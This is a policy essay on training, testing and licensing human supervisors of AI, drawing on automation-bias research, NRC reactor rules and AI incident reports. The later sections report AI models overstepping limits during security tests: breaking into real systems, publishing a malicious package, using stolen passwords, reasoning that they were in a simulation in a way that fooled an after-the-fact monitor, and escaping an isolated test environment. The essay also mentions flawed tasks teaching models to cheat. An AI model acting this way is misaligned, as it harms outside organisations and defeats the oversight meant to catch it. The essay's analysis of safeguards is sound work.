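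*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which all 24 students were warned that their diagnostic aid could fail and told to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed during training, when it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. In the main session, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had also practised with missed alarms.

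The benefit was narrow, because practice with missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more carefully. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In a companion experiment, people who practiced with wrong diagnoses then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely while the aid was silent. A course for hospital safety officers would therefore need to cover each main kind of failure separately, such as missed bleeds, false reports of bleeds, and a dashboard that has stopped updating.

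Students who had only been warned learned from the aid's first failure what the others had learned in training. When the aid missed a second fault, they did nearly as well as the trained students. The training helped mainly with the first failure, which in real work may be the one that hurts somebody.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) reports a larger version of this experiment with 88 students, who had all first passed a test of finding faults without the aid. At the start of the session, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis. Later, after a run of correct diagnoses, it gave all of them a wrong one. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

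It is less clear how long the protection lasts. After five correct diagnoses, none of the students with the early experience made the error, compared with six of those without it. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the numbers were two and three, and the groups were too small to show whether any benefit remained. The students with the early experience kept checking slightly more of the readings throughout. A regulator would need results over months to set a requalification interval, and neither experiment followed anyone for that long.

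Checking more readings did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading needed to recognize that it was wrong, and four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A rule requiring supervisors to open the right screens would not have prevented these five students' mistakes.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who also worked on the Berlin experiments, were more pessimistic in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This fits the experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still made the mistake. They also found that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as in the Berlin simulation, where students also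 had to log readings and respond to signals. An employer could reduce that problem by giving supervisors fewer competing tasks.

These were small groups of students using a simple aid, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals supervising modern AI. The method is still the most promising available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists training with cases known to be wrong as one of its conditions for real oversight.

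### Courses, warnings and experience

People who have taken a general course in AI can still be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. Because the suggestions for the other three cases were sound, the errors probably lowered scores by more than 12 points on the cases where they appeared.

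Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Scores might have fallen much further without it. Testing that would take four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each working with and without planted errors. Surprisingly few studies have done this.

Telling people about a specific fault may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one from each pair, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic"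 one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals with the generic AI followed it as often as the other group followed the fair one. Professionals working alone had tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following either AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it blindly. The professionals often overrode the AI, but they did not single out its discriminatory advice. In interviews, participants said they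 put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with giving people data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment tested neither.

Experience in the field seems to partly protect people from being misled by AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the very experienced ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews this and similar medical research and treats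 the evidence of harm from relying on AI as preliminary, because it comes from single or weakly designed studies.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing tasks that resembled their own work, whereas many of the other studies asked paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had little reason to check the advice carefully. Some of the alarming results in this field may therefore exaggerate how badly a professional supervisor would do.

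People who defer less to AI do not always have better judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Participants identified an object, then saw a recommendation that might contradict their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public, but the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice. West Point selects its cadets as well as training them, so its training may not explain the difference.

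Changing the task can help regardless of how people are trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI when they saw its advice before making up their own minds. A trainer can teach radiologists to read the scan first, but software that hides the AI's answer until they have entered their own would be more reliable.

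### Long shifts and rare errors

Most of these experiments last an hour or two and give participants several errors to catch, whereas a person supervising a deployed AI system may wait days for one. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer moving round a blank clock face for two hours and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They began to miss more of the jumps within half an hour. Later researchers found that this kind of watching is tiring and stressful, even though the person watching seems to be doing nothing.

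People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. In a study published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, as an airport screener searches a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Further experiments indicated that the searchers could still tell a tool from clutter just as well (their sensitivity), but needed more evidence before reporting one (their criterion).

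That makes the problem easier to treat. In 2007 the team found that short bursts of practice, with frequent tools and immediate feedback, helped people keep a sensible criterion afterwards, when tools were rare. A remote assistant for driverless cars could do ten minutes of difficult scenes at the start of a shift and again after a break. The practice would probably produce more false alarms as well as more hits, since it makes people more willing to flag things without making them more perceptive, but the extra false alarms are worth accepting when a car is approaching a school bus.

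Warm-ups help only people who examine outputs one at a time. A clinical safety officer looks for changes in totals, and software can monitor those without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

### Whether oversight asks too much of people

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks many oversight rules require something people cannot do. In a 2022 article, he reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that explanations and instructions have not fixed this. He also argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it lets an agency adopt a flawed or unjust system while assuring the public that a human is in control. When the system does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the human.

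Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms run unsupervised.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone gave sceptics more evidence. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the stronger of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the stronger partner when that was the person and fall short when it was the AI. Those AI systems are now several generations old, and newer ones are more often the stronger partner. Even GPT-4 was the stronger partner in a trial that Sánchez reviews, scoring 92% alone, while doctors scored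 76% with its help and 74% without it.

A supervisor whose system is usually right should rarely step in, because each false alarm risks replacing a good output with a worse one. But average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, because a supervisor who lowers it slightly may still be well worth having if they prevent one death.

One reply to Green is that much of the evidence concerns people reviewing single decisions, often in fields they do not know. It is less informative about experts, or about engineers who look for faults across thousands of conversations. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepted in 2023 that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argued that institutions should plan for this, for example by limiting overseers' terms and having them decide in groups.

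Others would keep the legal requirement and make organisations prove that they meet it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts much of the sceptics' case. In its authors' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But the article also cites successes, such as child welfare workers who corrected faulty advice, so it calls for the law to require tests of whether oversight works in each case. Green proposes a similar remedy.

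Green's argument is strongest against certificates that people earn by attending a course, because they would make failing supervision look respectable. A demanding performance test could expose the failure if the regulator published the results. If well-trained, experienced candidates kept failing, the most likely explanation would be that nobody can do the job as the company has designed it, and the regulator would have grounds to restrict the system.

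### Skills that fade

Training also has to make up for what people forget. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that a machine that handles the routine work leaves its operator with the hardest cases and takes away the practice needed to handle them. A 2014 study of 16 airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that the skills closest to supervision fade first. In a simulator without the usual automation, the pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures.

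The best-known evidence from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

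*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives reasons for caution. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Budzyń and his co-authors have since called their study hypothesis-generating.

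Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes one that covered more than 4,700 matched cases over three years at a single centre. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when working without AI, and weaker ones stayed the same. The research team included developers of the AI software, so independent results deserve more weight.

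The other study, a trial in Norway, is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, this group's performance afterwards was about the same as before.

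The Polish study estimated that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%. In the Norwegian trial, the margin of error allows for at most about a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp. The two studies measured slightly different things, and some of the less experienced Norwegians did only a few procedures in the last phase. Even so, the trial suggests that a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in those clinics. The conflicting results don't come from rival research groups, since Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

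People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Scientific American describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. The researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, report that engineers who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the material afterwards, while those who worked without one averaged 67%. A new engineer who learns the job with AI may never learn enough to notice its mistakes.

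Doctors who commented on the Polish study have suggested remedies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that some of the change seen in the study may be "skill reallocation", in which doctors stop practising what the machine does well and give more attention to something else. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI turned off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. These measures are sensible but untested, and Mori told *Scientific American* that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

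A requalification rule based on hours worked, like the one for reactor operators, would not solve this problem, because a radiologist could work full time with AI and never practise reading unaided. The rule could also require a set number of unaided readings, done on old scans so that patients aren't deprived of a tool that helps them. An on-call chatbot engineer needs to practise diagnosing faults without help from an AI model, which may be unavailable, or wrong in the same way as the system it is inspecting. The engineer doesn't need to practise answering users, since people don't do that work by hand for millions of users.

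### Designing a valid test

The evidence on training suggests that a performance test for AI supervisors who review outputs one by one, such as radiologists checking an AI tool, could have four parts.

| Part | What the candidate faces | What the examiner measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 600 outputs, 100 of them with planted errors | Hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| Rare errors | A full-length shift with two or three planted errors | Whether attention lasts |
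| Response | A fault that requires action | Speed, choice of action and whom the candidate informs |
| Unaided work | Cases without the AI's advice | The skill needed when the system is off or wrong |

Errors planted in an exam should come from real incidents where possible, because invented ones may be too obvious. They should include each important kind of failure, since practice with one kind may not help with another. Examiners should also include good outputs that look odd, so that nobody can pass by flagging everything unusual. Several experts should agree on the right answer to each case beforehand. Candidates should not know how many errors to expect, and examiners will have to replace cases regularly because later candidates will hear about them.

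Suppose the examiner wants to pass supervisors who catch 90% of errors and flag 2% of good outputs, and to fail those who catch 80% and flag 5%. A reasonable pass mark would be at least 86 of the 100 errors caught, with no more than 16 false alarms among the 500 good outputs. About three in 1,000 of the weaker supervisors would pass by luck. About one in ten of the stronger ones would fail, so candidates should have a second attempt. At 30 seconds for each output, this part would take five hours, preferably spread over two days. Setting a separate pass mark for each kind of error would require a longer test.

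The log should record which information the candidate looked at, and the examiner should occasionally pause the exercise to ask what that information showed. The Berlin researchers used such questions to find students who had looked at the right readings without taking them in. Candidates with this habit need different practice from those who never opened the screen.

The rare-error part is the least precise, because two or three errors provide little evidence about one person. An employer can gather better evidence by planting errors in daily work, as airports do with luggage screeners. If a supervisor reviews 1,000 outputs a day and the software plants two errors among them, the employer will have 100 results after 50 shifts. The planted errors would also make errors three times as common as the one in 1,000 assumed earlier, which might keep people more alert.

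Supervisors who look for trends need a different exercise. Examiners could give an on-call engineer several weeks of complaints, test results and release notes in which two small changes have combined to cause a fault, as with the overlapping changes that confused Anthropic's engineers. Other sets of records should contain no fault, only the usual complaints. The score would combine how long the engineer took to find real faults with the number of unnecessary rollbacks.

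Finally, the examiner has to check whether the test predicts performance at work by comparing candidates' scores with how many planted errors they catch over the following year. The comparison needs to include some candidates who narrowly failed, who would work under close supervision during that year. Until the results are in, a regulator would do better to use the test to decide who needs more practice than to decide who may work.

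## Does safety depend on what the supervisor does?

An accurate test of skill is useful only if the supervisor's skill affects whether people get hurt. American nuclear regulators now ask whether this is true of reactor operators. Under Part 53, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in March 2026, a plant that can get through an accident without human help does not need individually licensed operators. AI companies have published enough about their own failures to allow a rough version of the same analysis, which suggests that their staff lacked information or authority more often than skill.

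### Reactors that do not rely on their operators

Part 53 is optional, and companies can still apply under the older rules, as a law firm's summary, Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, explains. When the NRC approves a plant under Part 53, it puts the plant in one of two classes. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists five conditions for the class that relies less on people:

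- The plant stays within its safety limits even if nobody acts to control an accident.
- Its risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and how bad they would be, confirms this.
- The designers have not assigned any function that safety requires to a person.
- The safety features still work after any plausible human mistake, and nobody has to operate them by hand when equipment fails.
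- The backup layers of protection are adequate without any important human action.

A small reactor that sheds heat fast enough to stay cool without pumps might qualify. The fourth condition is the most demanding because it covers harm that staff might cause as well as harm they might fail to prevent. A plant that fails even one of the five conditions is "interaction-dependent", and its operators need individual licences much like those under the older rules.

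At a self-reliant plant, eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* issues a "general license" to anyone whose job may involve working the controls. Operators don't apply for it, and the NRC sends them no document. It covers only the plant where they work and ends when they leave the post. The NRC can still suspend an individual operator's licence, for example for illegal drug use or conduct that endangers the plant. The NRC probably kept a licence because the Atomic Energy Act directs it to license the people who operate reactors.

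These operators must still train and pass examinations, but the plant runs both. Under eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the plant must base its training on an analysis of the job and give operators practice at the real controls or on a simulator that matches the reactor's fuel. It must keep each operator's examination answers for as long as that person works there. An operator who fails a requalification examination cannot return to operating duties until they retrain and pass. The NRC approves the programme in advance and may observe the examinations.

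| | Individual licence under Part 53 | General licence under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| How a person gets it | Applies to the NRC and passes an examination | Passes the plant's examination and takes the post |
| What the NRC approves | The programme and each initial examination | The programme only |
| Who gives the examination | The NRC or the plant | The plant |
| Retesting | At least every 24 months | At an interval that the plant proposes |
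| Medical examination | Every two years | None set in Part 53 |
| Who can waive an examination | The NRC | The plant, within its approved programme |
| When the licence ends | After six years, unless renewed | When the person leaves the post |

One commenter on the draft thought even this was too much, arguing that if no safety function depends on the operators, the simulator rules are an excessive burden and continuous qualification could replace formal retesting. The NRC (2026) replied that it had to approve the programmes to keep licensing conditions uniform and needed periodic examinations to confirm that operators still knew their job. Elsewhere in its replies, it calls these operators' effect on safety "minimal".

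There are two reasons to examine reactor operators even if their actions hardly matter to safety. First, they still have duties. The federal rule, as republished on CustomsMobile, requires them to be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working, send out maintenance staff, and carry out their part of the emergency plan. Second, the analysis that found no need for them could be wrong, and keeping them trained is a fairly inexpensive way to guard against that.

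Another commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the protections that can make a plant self-reliant. The NRC declined because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as the physical properties of the design or engineered barriers against human error. That standard would be hard for AI systems to meet. For example, a driverless car relies on software to protect it when a remote agent gives it a bad answer.

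### A test for other jobs

Part 53 suggests a way to decide which AI supervisors need a licence. The government has a reason to examine a supervisor if safety depends on what that person does in the post. Otherwise, it can approve the employer's training programme and leave the rest to the employer.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Let f be the number of dangerous situations a system meets in a year, s the share that its automatic safeguards fail to handle, and m the share of the remaining ones that the supervisor also fails to handle. The expected number of harmful incidents is

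f × s × m

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars meets 1,000 dangerous situations a year and the software handles 99% of them, which leaves ten. If the public would accept ten incidents a year, the fleet is safe enough without supervisors. If it would accept only two, supervisors must prevent at least eight of the ten, and an examiner should test whether they can.

The calculation assumes that the software and the supervisor fail independently, but a blurred camera image could make both fail, and m would then be much higher than it looked in training. The calculation also leaves out incidents that the supervisor causes, which the NRC's fourth condition covers. In Austin, safety depended on the remote agent by the NRC's standard. The Waymo car had already stopped for the school bus when the agent's wrong answer sent it past, and the software did not reject the advice.

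Nobody makes this finding for AI systems. Perkins Coie expects the lighter staffing rules to reduce operating costs for some reactor designs, so a reactor company has a motive to claim that its plant is self-reliant, but it must persuade the NRC. An AI company would have the same motive and could simply declare that its system did not rely on supervisors. A finding about an AI system would also go out of date quickly, because a chatbot may get new instructions several times a month. Reactor designs change slowly, and a self-reliant plant must keep its design within the five conditions, according to CustomsMobile.

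### Whether a better supervisor would have helped

The agent in Austin is the clearest case for an individual licence. The agent had a picture, a question, probably only seconds to answer, and enough authority to set the car moving. A more skilled person would very likely have answered correctly if the picture was clear. If it was not, the agent needed permission to say that it was unclear, and training would have helped less.

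Testers with the right skill had doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in April 2025. They were experienced model designers, but OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against good scores on standard tests, none of which measured flattery. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, so there may have been no single bad change for a reviewer to find.

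OpenAI's management decided to go ahead with the release. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. That promise addresses the failure more directly than a certificate for the testers would, although a licensed tester might have been harder to overrule.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the staff who monitored the model after the release had plenty of evidence to examine. They took the weekend to conclude that something was wrong. A standing rule to restore the old version on reasonable suspicion and investigate afterwards might have saved a day. A supervisor would have needed judgement to apply the rule, since some users complain about every update.

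At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, circumvented the company's code review. This account comes from xAI's statement, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* and by VentureBeat. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed and the problem was fixed within a few hours. xAI did not name the person responsible. According to The Decoder, the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

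Anyone reading Grok's replies that night could have seen, without special skill, that they had nothing to do with the questions. A person on duty with the power to restore the old instructions might have fixed the problem in minutes, and xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team. But software that blocks any change until a second person approves it would have been a better safeguard. The threat of losing a licence might have deterred whoever made the change, but so might the threat of being fired.

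A monitoring team can do less about a fault that a company builds in by accident. In July 2025 xAI explained two more problems with Grok (quoted in Willison 2025). When asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Nobody had broken a rule this time. Testers who were good at thinking of odd questions might have found both problems before users did, which is an argument for having skilled people in testing, before supervision begins.

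Anthropic's trouble in the summer of 2025 came mostly from its tools. Three bugs in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. One lasted from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September, according to Anthropic's notice, quoted by Willison. The company's review, quoted by InfoQ (2025), describes "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs had different symptoms on different hardware.

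The engineers had time and full authority, but they could not see the fault clearly. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's own review, explains that the company's evaluations did not pick up the degradation users were reporting. Privacy rules, though good ones, also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with a routine change that day in how the company distributed requests among its servers. An engineer with a habit of checking recent changes first might have made the connection sooner. That habit can probably be taught, though the gain would be modest.

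Anthropic responded partly by running quality checks continuously on the live system. The following spring, its coding assistant got worse anyway, and users again led the company to the faults. The worst bug had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Another qualified reviewer might not have found it either. Anthropic now plans to release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

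These quality problems frustrated customers, but nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that anyone was hurt. A licence designed for jobs where people could die would be out of proportion, even though a sharper engineer would have saved users a lot of trouble.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

A more serious set of failures came to light in July 2026. Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests, in which a model attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were not yet in ordinary use, so the people running the tests were not AI supervisors in the usual sense, but watching the models would have been much the same work as supervising deployed ones.

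Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about it. In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used passwords from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

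According to Anthropic's later assessment of four incidents, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A person watching would have had time to intervene, but generally nobody was watching. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but usually had software check a sample of the records afterwards. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

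Anthropic's staff acted quickly once they looked. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they began reviewing records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. They stopped all security tests that day and identified three incidents the next. They evidently had the skill and authority to act, but they had lacked an alarm for unexpected internet traffic and a rule that somebody must check that a test environment is sealed before it is used. Such a check would suit the Dublin proposal for an architect who signs off systems, because the architect would have a reason to ask for proof that the environment is sealed before signing.

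A supervisor who had been watching might still have been misled if they read only Mythos 5's reasoning, where the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that the model had explained away considerable evidence against this, and that it often carried on even when researchers changed the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The network log would have been a better guide, just as the Three Mile Island crew needed a better indicator than the light on their panel. Supervisors could learn to check a model's explanation against something the model did not write.

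In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Both accounts can be true, because a sealed network would have prevented the harm and a better model would have stopped on its own.

In some accidents, no supervisor could have helped much. In NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), professional engineer Steve Yates describes one at an Australian coal mine. In 2023, self-driving trucks there stopped after losing contact with their central system. An excavator operator lowered his bucket and got out of the cab. As he was returning, the connection came back, and a truck started up, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was injured. The operator could see that the trucks had stopped,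 but he could not control when they restarted. The system needed to make the trucks wait for confirmation that the area was clear.

The table sorts these incidents by what seems to have been the main cause.

| Incident | Time to act | Authority of the staff | Main cause | What a better-qualified supervisor might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and the school bus | Seconds | The agent's answer moved the car | Skill or tools, not yet settled | Possibly the outcome |
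| OpenAI's flattering update | Days | Testers could object but not block it | Management | Little without power to block the release |
| xAI's unauthorised change | Hours | Not public | Procedure | A faster repair, if on duty |
| Anthropic's bugs in 2025 | Weeks | Full, once they found the faults | Tools | A somewhat earlier diagnosis |
| Tests open to the internet | 10 to 34 hours a run | Full | System design and procedure | A great deal, if anyone had been watching |
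| The haul truck | Moments | None over the restart | System design | Nothing |

Skill is a likely main cause in only one of the six incidents, but the table understates its importance. When a supervisor notices a fault early and fixes it, there is no public incident, so a list of failures omits the best evidence for skill. Roe makes the same complaint about control rooms. The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves, and the software industry's habit of reviewing failures without blame may lead them to describe a person's mistake as a gap in procedure.

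### More actions than people can read

All of this assumes that a person could in principle look at what the system is doing. That is becoming less realistic as companies run large numbers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Suppose N agents each take a actions an hour, software sends a share r of those actions to a person, and each review takes t minutes. The number of reviewers needed, all working without a break, is

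N × a × r × t / 60

A company whose 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour needs 20 people on duty to review 1% of those actions at two minutes each. If the agents become ten times as fast, the company must either have 200 people on duty or keep 20 and review only one action in 1,000.

Waiting makes this worse. If flags arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait for a single reviewer as t × u / (1 − u), where t is the average review time and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average two minutes, the average wait is two minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and 38 minutes when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. During a 38-minute wait, an agent that continues at 60 actions an hour will take 38 more actions before anyone looks at the flagged one. Reviewers' idle time keeps the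 wait short, but a manager who sees it may think the team is overstaffed.

Software therefore has to do the first monitoring and, in many cases, pause the agent until a person decides. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic added a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It prevents the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The same company searched about 481 million records for further incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per record, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 4,450 years to read all the records and about 85 years to read the 9.2 million. The search found the four known incidents and no others as bad or worse. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

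Monitoring software also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. If a human supervisor relied on the same reasoning, s and m in the earlier calculation would rise together. The good results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic tested the monitors on incidents it already knew about.

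People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic trains its models on many practice tasks, and flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat. Software checks the tasks and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating tasks faster than it could vet them, so it stopped changing them for about a month to catch up. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

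The reviewers' mistake helps show who needs a licence. Reading a thousand routine outputs that software has already checked may add little to safety. If a company's safety depends on anyone in such a system, it depends on the person who can overrule the software's warning, because they could undo its protection with one click, and on whoever chooses what the software looks for and how sensitive it is.

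### Fewer supervisors or safer systems

Some people would conclude that companies need fewer supervisors with better qualifications. Once software handles the easy cases, the ones that reach a person are harder, and a mistake can affect a whole fleet. Training and examining 20 people thoroughly costs far less than doing the same for 2,000, which also weakens the objection that a licence would make staff scarce. Part 53 requires something similar. Every plant, including a self-reliant one, must have engineering expertise available to the shift for situations that the procedures and training do not cover. The engineer must know the plant and have either a Professional Engineer's licence or a degree in engineering or physical science.

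The weakness of this plan is that people who get only the hardest cases lack the practice to handle them, as Bainbridge pointed out. The company would have to give its experts simulated faults, some routine work, and enough spare time to think. It would also need to resist cutting the number of supervisors before improving their training.

Others would spend the money on the system rather than on its supervisors. Yates wants the software that limits an industrial AI system to run on the machine itself, so that the limits still hold when the network fails. Factories already do this with simple controllers that can close a valve without a signal from a distant computer. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a gradual release, a second approval for every change in its instructions and a way to restore the old version in minutes. These protections work at any hour, and boredom doesn't weaken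 them. In most of the incidents in the table, such a change would probably have helped more than a better-qualified person on shift.

But how well a safeguard works depends on the people who build and check it. The sealed network in Anthropic's tests was supposed to be such a safeguard, and the company admits it had been relying largely on that one layer. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of a test environment that really was isolated. Moving effort to design means relying more on engineers and inspectors, so they become the people worth examining. The NRC could relax its rules for operators because it reviews the whole plant before it starts up.

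How far a company can go in this direction depends on what happens when the system stops. Some reactors can shut down and cool themselves indefinitely. A hospital can switch off its scan-reading tool because radiologists can read the scans without it, though more slowly. A chatbot can usually go back to last week's version. A driverless car can pull over, but it may then block an ambulance or get hit from behind, and even pulling over can be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved towards the kerb and dragged her more than 20 feet because its sensors had not detected that she was trapped underneath. This probably happened too fast for any remote supervisor to prevent.

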